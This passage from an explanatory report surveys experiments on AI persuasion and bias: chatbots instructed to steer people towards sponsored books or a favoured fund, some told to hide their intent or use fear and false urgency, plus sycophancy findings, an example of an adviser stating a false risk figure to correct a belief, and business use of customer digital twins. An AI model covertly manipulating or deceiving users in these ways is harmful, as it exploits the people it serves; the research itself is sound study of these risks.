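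In two groups, the sponsored books simply appeared near the top of the search results or first among the chatbot's recommendations. In the other three, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of these three groups received a warning and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book. In another, the chatbot was told to hide what it was doing.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | People who chose one | Detection score |
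|---|---|---|
| Search page, placed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, placed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot, persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot, hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted, averaged across participants. Those who noticed no promotion scored zero, and they account for most of the zeros. With open persuasion, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured.

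Placing the sponsored books first had little effect in either format, so the difference came from persuasion rather than the chat window. The chatbots praised the sponsored books and linked them to the reader's tastes, while giving the other books short, flat descriptions or adding warnings about them. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had played down the alternatives. This is only a correlation, because the chatbots chose their own tactics.

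The label and warning reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant. But Salvi and colleagues had planned the experiment to detect differences of about 10 points, so it may have missed a smaller effect. They also ran the group with labels about two weeks after the group without.

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots had really convinced participants, because people who had only given in to pressure would have taken the dollar more often. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion.

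The steering may have worked because many people didn't care much which book they got, which would make their choices easier to change. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet most people in every group preferred a dollar to the book. The sponsored books were also chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others. As in the game with the squares, the experiment shows strong steering but little harm.

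### Chatbots that steer financial choices

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the financial part, participants divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a safe fund and a risky one. They then either discussed the funds with a chatbot secretly instructed to favour one, or read cards with arguments for one side. After dividing the money again, they could invest a real bonus of about a dollar in their chosen strategy. The researchers told them the bonus might double, stay the same or halve.

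People who had talked to the chatbot were significantly more likely to move towards the favoured fund than those who had read the cards, and more likely to invest the bonus. The researchers had told one version of the chatbot to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. They had given another version only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. The version told to manipulate was better at strengthening views people already leaned towards, but the two did not differ significantly in how often they reversed people's views or led them to invest the bonus.

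In the public policy part of the study, the researchers found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of the first version's messages and 8.8% of the second's. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success at changing people's minds. How often a chatbot tries to exploit people's weaknesses is therefore a poor guide to how much it influences them.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the conversation itself helped people engage with the technical details, which may explain part of the chatbot's advantage. Investing the bonus was also not necessarily a mistake. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) tested advice that was more clearly harmful. Its 233 participants made hypothetical financial and emotional decisions in which some options were better for them than others. Those who dealt with manipulative AI agents shifted towards the harmful options significantly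 more often than those who dealt with a neutral one.

Neither Salvi and colleagues nor Akbulut and colleagues describe giving the chatbot a behaviour model trained on people's choices. The chatbots had only their instructions, their ordinary training and the conversation. The results therefore show that a company can steer people without a separate behaviour model, but they don't show how much more it could do with one. Researchers could measure this by giving the same sales chatbot to two groups of customers and adding predictions of each customer's mistakes for only one group. This would also test whether Pilli and Nallur's predictions of bias during a conversation are good enough to act on.

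### From the simulation to the market

The drop from 76.4% to 70% in the first experiment is an example of a common problem with optimising against a model. A steering program looks for whatever works best on the simulated player, and some of what it finds will work only because the model is wrong about people. The search also leads the simulated player into situations that were rare in the training data, where the model's predictions are least reliable. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks very small to limit this problem. They think differences between the two groups of participants may also have contributed to the drop.

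Training a steering program also requires a simulated player that can play a whole game based on its own earlier choices, which Centaur had trouble doing in tests by Namazova and colleagues. A program trained on a model with this weakness could learn tactics that fail on people. As one remedy, Dezfouli and colleagues propose trying the tactics on people, retraining the model on the results, and repeating the process. An online shop could do this every day with its own customers, so the gap between simulated and real behavior might shrink faster in business than in the laboratory.

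Small stakes make the results harder to apply to markets. Players in the first game earned one cent per smiley face, and nobody in the e-book experiment spent their own money. People may think more carefully about a mortgage. But higher stakes don't remove every bias. Paying Tversky and Kahneman's subjects for accuracy did not reduce anchoring. A seller with more to gain would also put more effort into persuasion and promote products that suit the customer instead of random ones.

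The tasks were also short. Most people finished the e-book experiment in about 11 minutes. Over months, customers might become suspicious, as the trivia teams did within 15 rounds. But those teams learned the correct answer after every question, while someone who buys the wrong insurance may not find out for years, if ever. A seller would also have that time to learn more about the customer.

The steering program in the game with the squares controlled everything the player saw. Few businesses have that much control, since a shopper can close the page, read a review or ask a friend. Perhaps the closest equivalent is an app that decides when each user receives a voucher or bonus points. Only trials with paying customers can show how much of the effect remains when people are free to leave.

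The results may not carry over from one market to another. In the health part of the study by Akbulut and colleagues, participants chose between two invented food supplements. The chatbot did not make them significantly more likely to pay for a trial than the cards did, and the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that has learned to steer American investors would have to test its methods again before relying on them to sell vitamins in India, and a regulator would have to test them again to find out how dangerous they were there.

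## Experiments on advice: AI decision support that carries human biases

A decision aid can mislead people even if nobody designed it to. If it has learned to make the mistakes people make, it will tend to give bad advice on the same questions its users get wrong.

### Why shared errors are worse

Suppose that a shopper answers a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a warranty is worth its price, and is wrong 20% of the time. An AI adviser is also wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in

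0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04,

or 4% of cases. If the adviser makes exactly the same mistakes as the shopper, both are wrong in 20% of cases. In general,

both wrong = (shopper's error rate × adviser's error rate) + covariance,

where the covariance is the amount by which shared errors exceed what chance would produce. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) uses this quantity to measure how far the errors of people and AI systems overlap.

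| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 0 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Both right | 64% | 72% | 80% |
| Only one right | 32% | 16% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 5.9% | 14.3% | 20% |

An adviser's agreement is good evidence when its errors are independent of the shopper's. A shopper who was 80% sure of an answer can then be 94% sure after the adviser agrees. If the adviser makes the same errors as the shopper, its agreement adds no evidence, but it looks the same to the shopper.

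An adviser with independent errors helps by disagreeing with the shopper, which shows which answers need checking. When the two disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so a shopper who settled disagreements with a coin toss would still be wrong 20% of the time. If the shopper instead takes those questions to a third person who is also independently wrong 20% of the time, the overall error rate falls to 4% + (32% × 20%) = 10.4%. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) favours this kind of approach, in which people and AI systems judge separately and someone combines the results. An adviser that shares all the shopper's errors would never prompt such a check, because it never disagrees.

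Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, studied users who don't know exactly how accurate their AI adviser is. If the AI's estimates are at least somewhat related to the truth, and its errors are unrelated or opposite to the user's, the user can always gain by giving the estimates a little weight. If their errors tend to go in the same direction, the user can be sure of gaining only when the AI is accurate enough, or the user inaccurate enough, to make up for the overlap. Byun and Wilder then compared people's predictions with language models' on forecasting and social science questions, and found that the two groups' errors did tend to go in the same direction. Prompting the models differently, for example by telling them to focus on factors that others may have missed, reduced the overlap but did not reliably remove it.

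### When agreement looks like confirmation

People seem to treat an AI system's agreement as evidence even when it isn't. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people read descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence. A supposed AI symptom checker then recommended a diagnosis aloud. The researchers had set it to agree with participants half the time, whatever they chose, so its agreement gave no information about the right answer. Participants still became more confident when it agreed, and their confidence hardly changed when it disagreed. They switched diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the system disagreed and in 1.2% when it agreed.

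The same thing can happen to experts. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which pathologists estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. When a pathologist's estimate was wrong and the AI's estimate matched it, the AI reinforced the mistake.

Asking several AI systems doesn't necessarily help. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made a judgment, saw the opinions of a panel of AI advisers, and judged again. When the question was whether a defendant would reoffend, average confidence rose from 3.66 to 4.06 if the panel was unanimous and fell from 3.69 to 3.46 if it was divided. Gaining confidence from agreement is reasonable if the advisers err independently, but three chatbots that learned from much the same text may share a mistake, and their agreement would then be little better evidence than one opinion. *A Bayesian Framework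 for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls the failure to allow for such overlap "correlation neglect" and shows in a theoretical model that it can make people decide worse with AI advice than alone.

A chatbot can also adopt a user's error during the conversation. According to the review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Cheng and colleagues found in 2026 that leading chatbots often flatter users or side with them, which increases users' trust and dependence. Such a chatbot could share most of its user's biases even if it had few of its own.

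### Biases in financial choices

How far a model shares people's errors depends on the question. Bini and colleagues found that models became more like people on questions about preferences and more rational on questions about beliefs. They asked each question 100 times. The table covers the four models they concentrated on: Meta's Llama 3 70B, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's GPT-4.

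| Bias | Typical human answer | Models that gave it more than half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity aversion | Prefers known odds to unknown ones | All four |
| Diminishing sensitivity | Avoids risk over gains but seeks it over losses | All except Llama |
| Present bias | Is less patient about a delay that starts now than about the same delay later | All except GPT-4 |
| Narrow framing | Judges each gamble separately instead of adding them up | All except Claude |
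| Loss aversion | Refuses a favourable bet because of the possible loss | Claude and Gemini |
| Anchoring | Stays close to an irrelevant number | Claude and Llama |
| Gambler's fallacy | Expects a run of luck to reverse | None |

The question on diminishing sensitivity shows how this could affect advice. In one version, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the other, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The final amounts are the same, but most people take the certain option in the first version and gamble in the second. Three of the four models did the same every time. A client who asked such a model about the same investment in two ways could receive opposite advice, and would probably find both answers convincing.

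GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro also forecast a series of numbers from a chart, but Llama couldn't read charts. The forecasts were largely accurate one step ahead, but over five steps they had highs and lows lasting too long, as people's forecasts do. All the models in the study date from 2022 to 2024, so newer ones may have different biases. Some of the human-like answers may not be mistakes, since a client could have good reasons to prefer known odds.

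Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor slightly raised the share of rational answers, by 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences and 3.3 on questions about beliefs, averaged over 12 models. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating the best choice did not help. Adding a summary of prospect theory, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it describes, reduced the share of rational answers by about 29 points. Bini and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded the models. A company that adds a list of common biases to its chatbot's instructions should therefore check that the list hasn't made the advice worse.

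*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that prompts reduce some biases but not others. The prompts made three models much less likely to favour whichever option came first, but slightly less accurate on problems involving anchoring or sunk costs (money already spent that a person can't get back). The researchers then changed two models' activations directly, much as CoBRA does, but to weaken a bias. This reduced the share of biased answers by 26–32%. On other tests, Llama performed about as well as before, but Qwen's scores fell by up to 19 percentage points when the researchers targeted biases of judgment.

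### Summaries and purchases

An AI system can also influence a decision without recommending anything. In a study at the University of California San Diego, 70 people read either product reviews or summaries of them written by language models. According to the university's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading the original review. The difference is 32 percentage points, so participants were about 1.6 times as likely to say they would buy after reading a summary, not 32% more likely as the university states.

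The researchers chose summaries that drastically changed the tone of the review, for instance from negative to positive, and such summaries are rare. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), reports how often each change occurred in summaries of 1,000 Amazon reviews. Four small or older models turned a negative review into a positive summary only 1.4–2.2% of the time. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would be more likely to discourage a purchase. The experiment therefore shows that a distorted summary can have a large effect, but not that AI summaries generally make people buy more.

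Some of the distortion resembles people's frequent tendency to give too much weight to what they read first. Between 5% and 8% of the summaries were clearly closer to the beginning of the review than to the middle. If a review opens with praise and ends by reporting a broken hinge, the summary could leave out the hinge. Alessa and colleagues tried 18 ways of correcting such problems, and none of them worked for every model and task.

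### How a small bias grows

An AI system can also amplify a human bias and pass it back to people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time.

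The model enlarged the bias because the answers it was trained on were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate answers with a three-point bias towards "sad", its bias stayed at three points. It classified every set as sad when they trained it on random answers with the same bias. If the faces don't help predict a person's answer, and 53% of answers are "sad", then "sad" is always the best guess.

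Any company that turns a model of human behaviour into an adviser risks giving advice that carries human biases. If 70% of people pick the worse of two slot machines, an adviser that always recommends the model's most likely answer would recommend the worse machine every time.

A new group of 50 people then judged each face before seeing the biased model's answer. Before they saw any of the model's answers, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. By the last of six rounds, 61% of their initial answers were "more sad". People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such increase.

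Part of the difference came from how people regarded the source of the answers. They changed their own answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI and 11% of disagreements with other people. When the researchers presented other people's answers as an AI's, the rate was 32%.

In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points shifted their estimates by about 2 points, while an accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two effects were equally strong by the researchers' measures, but participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. People can therefore learn good judgment from an AI system as well as bad judgment, but they may not notice when they are learning a bias.

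### Keeping the bias after the AI is gone

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested what happens when the advice stops. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI was right about five kinds of sample but always wrong about the sixth, which had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

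| Errors on the samples that the AI got wrong | With AI available to the assisted group | After its removal |
|---|---|---|
| People who had AI advice first | 35% | 18% |
| People who never had it | 6% | 5% |

The assisted group also leaned towards the AI's error on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, where neither answer was correct. In a further experiment, practising alone first didn't protect people, and their errors rose from 7% to 37% once they had the AI's help. About 81% of them noticed that the AI made mistakes. But both parts of each experiment took place in one session, so the results don't show whether the bias would last for weeks.

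Warning people that an AI makes mistakes helps somewhat. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), students who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong had an error rate of 13% on the misleading samples, compared with 20% for those who read that 80% were correct and 29% for those who read neither. The difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant. In a later experiment, people who received a warning still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

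### Doctors and wrong advice

Training and experience only partly protect doctors from wrong AI advice. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The suggestions were probably wrong more often than those of a product in use would be, so the experiment is better evidence of how radiologists respond to an error than of how many errors a hospital should expect.

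Whether a doctor can recognise an error may matter more than where it came from. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased lists greatly reduced the benefit, and having the model reason further did not restore it. The less experienced physicians, who had the most to gain from good advice, were also less able to recognise bad advice.

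These experiments mostly used errors researchers had planted. An AI system trained on doctors' past diagnoses could instead repeat the errors that doctors commonly make. Its advice would then seem more plausible, and a second doctor might not catch the mistake.

### Shopping assistants and sales language

Chatbots are exposed to advertising too, though people may ask them what to buy because they don't trust it. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three models a list of ten skincare products, one from a well-known brand and nine from invented ones. When the products differed only in name, the models recommended the well-known brand in all 670 valid trials.

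The researchers then added sales language to an unknown brand's description and left the well-known brand's description neutral. The table shows how often the unknown brand won with this language. Without it, the unknown brand won about 4% of the time.

| Sales language | Overall | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority, such as a claimed clinical trial | 73.3% | 99% | 69% | 55% |
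| Social proof, such as customer testimonials | 50.7% | 81% | 69% | 7% |
| Anchoring | 12.9% | 3% | 34% | 0% |
| Scarcity | 11.6% | 1% | 32% | 0% |
| Loss aversion | 9.6% | 2% | 25% | 0% |

The models mostly ignored overt sales pressure, which would protect a shopper who tends to rush into buying when told that stock is limited. Earlier, *Bias Beware* (2025) found that claims of scarcity made models less likely to recommend a product, while claims of popularity and discounts made them more likely to.

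Claims that looked like evidence were much more effective. The clinical trials in this experiment were invented and the models could not check them, though responding to a real trial would be sensible. The invented claims had the same effect as a rating 0.17 stars higher or a price cut of about 15%. A shopper already inclined to believe such a claim would then hear it again from a seemingly independent adviser. Chu and Hou did not test human shoppers, so we don't know whether people would have been more sceptical than the models.

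The most aggressive authority claims raised the unknown brand's success rate to 92.5% with GPT-4o mini but cut it to 8.8% with Claude. The advantage disappeared when all the unknown brands made such claims, and the well-known brand again won 93.8% of the time. But a brand that stayed honest while its rivals made these claims received no recommendations, so each seller has a reason to make them too.

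### Advisers that correct the user's mistakes

An adviser might help most if it is most reliable where its user tends to make mistakes, rather than sharing those mistakes. It would use a behaviour model to predict the user's mistake and try to prevent it. For example, if it predicts that a customer will compare two loans by their monthly payments, it can put the total cost first. Li and Yin used this kind of design to alter explanations, and the altered explanations improved accuracy in three of four tasks.

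Participants did not know that anyone had altered those explanations, which also shows why correction is controversial. Suppose a customer thinks a phone has a 30% chance of breaking, when the true figure is 20%. The adviser's behaviour model predicts that the customer will move halfway towards any figure it gives. The true figure would leave the customer at 25%, so the adviser would have to say 10% to bring the customer to 20%. The customer would then have the right belief because of a false statement, and anyone who trusted the adviser completely would wrongly believe that the chance was 10%.

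Critics can call this paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good without their consent. The adviser selects what the customer should believe or buy, then words its advice to get that result, as a manipulative seller would. This is a problem even when the intentions are good, particularly if the adviser's owner earns a commission.

The objection is much weaker when the adviser openly corrects a factual mistake. The chance that a phone breaks is a matter of fact, and a customer who learns it is freer to choose well. But how much someone minds an unexpected repair bill is a preference, so an adviser that tries to reduce the customer's dislike of risk is replacing the customer's preferences with its own standard. Present bias is harder to classify. If a customer asks in January for a warning before any large purchase, a warning in June follows their request.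 But if the adviser has only inferred from old purchases that they would like to save more, it may be enforcing a plan they have dropped.

Poor predictions strengthen the objection, because an adviser that relies on them will often correct people who don't need it. An unnecessary warning does these people little harm, but a compulsory waiting period would delay them for no reason, and hiding an offer would take away a choice they could have made themselves.

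An adviser that leaves users alone also influences them, because it must put one of the two loans first and decide which figures to show. An adviser that corrects users can at least show the correction, explain it, and let them turn it off. A customer who has seen the total cost can still choose the loan with the lower monthly payment, and may need to if the rent is due this week.

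## Field evidence: simulated customers in business use

Outside the laboratory, customers can ignore a message, and most do. The closest thing to a field test of whether a human simulator helps a company influence them is a trial at a bank, which used digital twins of its customers to choose how to present its offers. Researchers at Columbia Business School and the consultancy Oliver Wyman described the trial in a September 2026 working paper. Deng and colleagues note that little is known about how digital twins perform in real marketing.

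### A trial with a bank's customers

Nordqvist (2026), in *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing*, describes a trial with about 330,000 customers and two experiments. In one, the bank offered credit cards, and in the other it invited customers to move their salary payments to the bank. The bank's existing models helped select the customers. One group received the usual messages. For the other group, the bank built twins from account and spending information and used them to help choose how to present the offer.

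With the twins, 6% more customers took the credit card and 25% more moved their salary payments than with the usual approach. These are relative increases, so if 2% of customers normally accept an offer, a 6% increase brings the share to 2.12% and a 25% increase brings it to 2.5%. The credit card result was only marginally significant, so it may be partly or wholly due to chance.

The twins may not explain the whole increase, because the customers in their group also received more varied messages. Variety alone could raise sales. People who have learned to ignore a bank's usual message may read a new one whatever it contains, and a customer who receives several different messages has several chances to find one appealing. A third group, with equally varied messages chosen at random, would have separated the effect of the twins from the effect of variety.

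Oliver Wyman funded the research and employs the first 12 authors. It advises banks, so it could profit from evidence that twins work. This is a reason to want a tougher comparison than the bank's existing practice, though it doesn't suggest that the numbers are wrong.

### Why higher sales don't show who gained

Neither percentage measures whether the customers were better off, because the bank counts each new cardholder as one conversion, however they use the card. Suppose a new cardholder runs up a balance of $2,000 at 22% interest, which costs $440 a year. If the balance replaces a loan at 30%, the card saves the customer $160 a year. If the customer would otherwise have saved up before buying, and expected to repay the card within a month, they lose $440 a year by misjudging how soon they would repay. Another customer may pay the bill in full every month and keep the rewards.

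To tell these customers apart, researchers would have to follow both groups for a year or more and compare their interest, fees, missed payments and complaints. The results could look different by then. In *The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers*, Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues tested a well-meant change that hid credit card customers' option to automatically pay exactly the minimum each month. After six months, the share of cardholders who paid only the minimum had fallen by 23%, but cardholders' debt had not fallen significantly. Many had set the automatic payment only slightly above the minimum. Others had not set one up at all, and missed payments increased.

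A test at iFood, a Brazilian food delivery company, avoids the bank trial's problem with varied messages. For a month, iFood used a language model to predict how 10% of its lapsed customers would respond to discounts, and kept its old forecasting method for the other 90%. *LCM-Promo* (2026) reports that both groups had the same budget rule and the same program for handing out discounts, so only the forecast differed. The language model estimated average responses for groups of customers rather than imitating individuals. Customers in each group shared a city and a mealtime, and were at a similar stage in their relationship with the company.

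Conversions rose by 1% and the cost of promotions fell by 6%, so iFood spent about 7% less on discounts per conversion (0.94 ÷ 1.01 = 0.93). Customers bought slightly more while receiving less in discounts, which shows that a company's results can improve while its customers get a worse deal. This isn't exploitation, because nobody is entitled to a discount and missing one is not a mistake.

### The companies that sell simulated customers

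Simile sells digital twins that companies can survey instead of real people. Its founders include Joon Sung Park, whose team built twins from interviews in 2024. Simile raised $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion in July 2026, less than six months after raising $100 million, according to *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026). Its clients include the consultancy Deloitte and the finance app Wealthfront, and it aims to eventually model everyone on Earth.

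The pharmacy company CVS Health used 400,000 of these twins in autumn 2025 to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. Most patients would probably want to be steered this way, though CVS also earns money when they refill a prescription.

The vendor Simile claims that its twins are 85–99% accurate. That figure means little without a definition and a baseline, since random answers scored 63% on the accuracy measure in the American twin studies. In Park's 2024 research, 85% meant that the twins matched people's survey answers 85% as well as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports a newer study in which twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they represented.

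Aaru, a rival valued at nearly $1 billion, builds simulated populations from public and licensed data instead of long interviews. Huxiu's Chinese article *AI开始预测人类* ("AI begins to predict humans", 2026) lists McDonald's and the accounting firm EY among Aaru's users. Aaru reportedly redid a complex EY survey in one day with closely matching results. It also wrongly predicted the 2024 US presidential election. One wrong call in a close election is weak evidence against a method, but predicting an unknown result is a harder test than reproducing a completed survey.

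*Synthetic Customers Earn Their Stripes*, from the consultancy Bain, describes simulated customers as accurate enough for quantitative research and says companies adopt them for speed, cost and lower risk. Bain advises companies on such projects, so it too has an interest in promoting them. The trade publication Customer Experience Dive writes that a growing number of businesses use customer twins to "understand, predict and influence" behaviour, and influencing behaviour goes beyond market research.

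### Which banks use them

Wright (2026) writes in *Banks Send in the Clones* that banks are quietly replacing real customers with algorithmic copies, partly to get around privacy laws. The article's examples support a narrower claim. Several of the banks use synthetic data, which are artificial records that resemble real ones. Such data can train a fraud detector without simulating how anyone would respond to an offer. Other banks have joined a testing programme run by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator. PYMNTS's *Banks Replace Real Customers With AI Clones for Product Testing* (2026) lists payments by AI agents, money-laundering detection and identity checks among the programme's uses, none of which requires a simulated customer.

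| Bank | Reported activity | Tests offers on simulated customers? |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Bank | Tries out messages on simulated groups, such as wealthy households, before a campaign | Yes, according to Wright, who cites Bain |
| JPMorgan Chase | Generates artificial financial data for risk management and product design | Not shown |
| NatWest, Monzo, Santander | Explore synthetic data for training AI models, and take part in the FCA programme | Not shown |
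| Barclays, Lloyds, UBS | Take part in the FCA programme | Not shown |

U.S. Bank is therefore the only bank reported to do something like the bank in the trial, and the report comes from a consultancy. Other banks may do the same without publicizing it.

### Exploitation without a simulator

Companies with many customers can already find out what works on them by running A/B tests, in which they show two random groups different versions of a page and compare the results. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024), a law article, describes companies that constantly adjust their wording, colours and layout based on data about how customers respond. Companies can discover profitable customer mistakes this way without understanding why customers make them.

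Amazon's paid membership, Prime, is a well-documented example. In June 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused Amazon of enrolling people who had not knowingly agreed to join and of making it hard to leave. Amazon's internal name for the cancellation process was Iliad, the title of Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. According to the FTC, cancelling on the website took customers through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options.

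Business Insider reported in 2022, from internal documents, that cancellations fell by 14% at one point in 2017 after Amazon introduced this process. According to the documents, Amazon also tried clearer sign-up pages but shelved them because fewer people joined. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing.

The case did not involve simulated customers. Amazon had millions of real customers, and their clicks were a better guide to its profits than responses from simulated customers would have been. A company with that much customer data would need some other reason to use a simulator.

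### Cost and speed

One reason is that real tests need many people. If 2% of customers normally accept an offer, a bank needs about 220,000 customers for each version of a message to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6% relative improvement by the usual statistical standard. Comparing 20 messages would take 4.4 million customers, more than many banks have. If a simulator first narrows the 20 messages to two, the real test takes 440,000. The simulator can help even if it isn't very accurate, as long as it ranks messages better than chance, because the real test will reveal many of its mistakes. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026), a study of online lending, proposes this kind of preliminary test to improve the design of field experiments and reduce their cost.

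A simulator built on a language model can also make a first guess about how customers will respond to a discount that nobody in their group has received. iFood's old method averaged recent orders for each combination of customer group and promotion, so every new discount or group needed a period of trial and error. This limited how finely the company could divide its customers. iFood's model ran for one hour a day on eight powerful GPUs, which would probably cost less than $100 a day to rent.

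The usual way to personalise messages is slow. *Agentic Personalisation of Cross-Channel Marketing Experiences* (2025) describes marketing staff who run one A/B test after another and sort customers into groups by hand. An ordinary A/B test also finds the version that works best on average, which may hide large differences between people. Suppose that half of a bank's customers accept a message about safety 4% of the time and a message about rewards 2% of the time, while the other half do the reverse. Either message, sent to everyone, gets a 3% response, so an A/B test shows a tie. A twin that sorted every customer correctly would raise the response to 4%. One that sorted only 56% correctly, like the American twins in the earlier example, would achieve

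0.56 × 4% + 0.44 × 2% = 3.12%,

a relative increase of 4%. Weak predictions could therefore produce a gain about as large as the one the bank saw with credit cards, though the example doesn't prove that the bank's gain arose this way.

Companies can get some of these benefits without simulated people. *Agentic Personalisation* proposes software agents that choose and test messages on real customers, and reports a field experiment with four products on a large app. A conventional statistical model trained on past A/B tests can also predict which customers will respond to which kind of message. Simulating customers probably has the greatest advantage for a small company with few customers, or a large one with a completely new offer.

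### Where real tests are still better

Twins can mislead a company about the effect of a change. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) used GPT-5.4 and detailed personal profiles to predict the results of two experiments, one on organ donation and one on green energy, in which people had to either opt in or opt out. The twins' estimates of the effect were substantially biased in both.

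Such predictions can still reduce the number of customers needed in a real experiment. A bank could predict each customer's response in advance, assign customers to two groups at random, and compare how far each group's responses differ from the predictions. Because the assignment is random, prediction errors affect both groups about equally and tend to cancel out. The reduction depends on the square of the correlation between predictions and responses. With a correlation of 0.20, as with the American twins, the bank would need only about 4% fewer customers, but with 0.59, as with the German ones, it would need about 35% fewer.

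Even surveys of real people can fail to predict how a design will affect behavior. In earlier online experiments, people said they would pay more of a credit card bill when the page did not show the minimum payment, apparently because the minimum acted as an anchor. Guttman-Kenney (2025), in *Targeting Higher Credit Card Payments*, tested this in a real payment app. After six monthly statements, payments had not increased. Cardholders were often short of cash, which mattered little when the payments were hypothetical. A simulator trained on the online experiments would probably have made the same wrong prediction.

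### Secrecy and missing complaints

Wright describes a simulated customer as one who never sleeps, costs a fraction of a penny to interview and never complains to regulators. The lack of complaints helps the company but can hurt everyone else. If a company tests a misleading page on 100,000 real people and one in a thousand complains, it receives 100 complaints, and some of those people may also contact a regulator or a journalist. The same test on simulated customers produces no complaints, so outsiders never learn which misleading pages the company considered.

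Simulation spares real people from the rejected versions, which is a benefit when a design is harmful. But the company still has to show the winning version to its customers, and by then it may have searched through thousands of alternatives. It could even use the simulator to find a version that would raise sales without provoking complaints. A company could search for such a design with real tests too, but it would learn which versions provoke complaints only after customers had complained.

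Real complaints also contain information that nobody thought to ask for. For example, a customer may be unable to find the cancel button in the seventh month of a subscription, but a simulated customer will have this problem only if someone simulates that month. A company that replaces tests with real customers by simulations would lose this information even if it didn't intend to deceive anyone.

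People may not know that anyone has simulated them. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) built customer twins from people's Reddit posts about products. The researchers stored each person's posts in a searchable database, and the language model looked up the relevant ones before choosing between products with different features. A seller could use the same method to study people who have never bought anything from it or agreed to take part in research.

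### Whether there is a confirmed case

None of the business uses described here is a confirmed case of a company using a human simulator to exploit customers. Confirming one would take evidence that the company used the simulator to decide what customers saw, that customers made a costly mistake as a result, and that the company profited from the mistake. The bank trial provides evidence only of the simulator's use. The Amazon case provides evidence of harm and profit but did not involve a simulator.

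Such exploitation could easily go unnoticed. A customer reading an offer can't tell whether a twin helped to choose the wording, and a bank that counts only conversions won't learn how many customers regret accepting. Investigators would probably have to rely on the company's own records, as the FTC did with Amazon's internal documents. Those records might be unusually revealing, because somebody has to specify in writing what the simulator should look for.

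## Tests against past trials: simulated people for trying out policies and products

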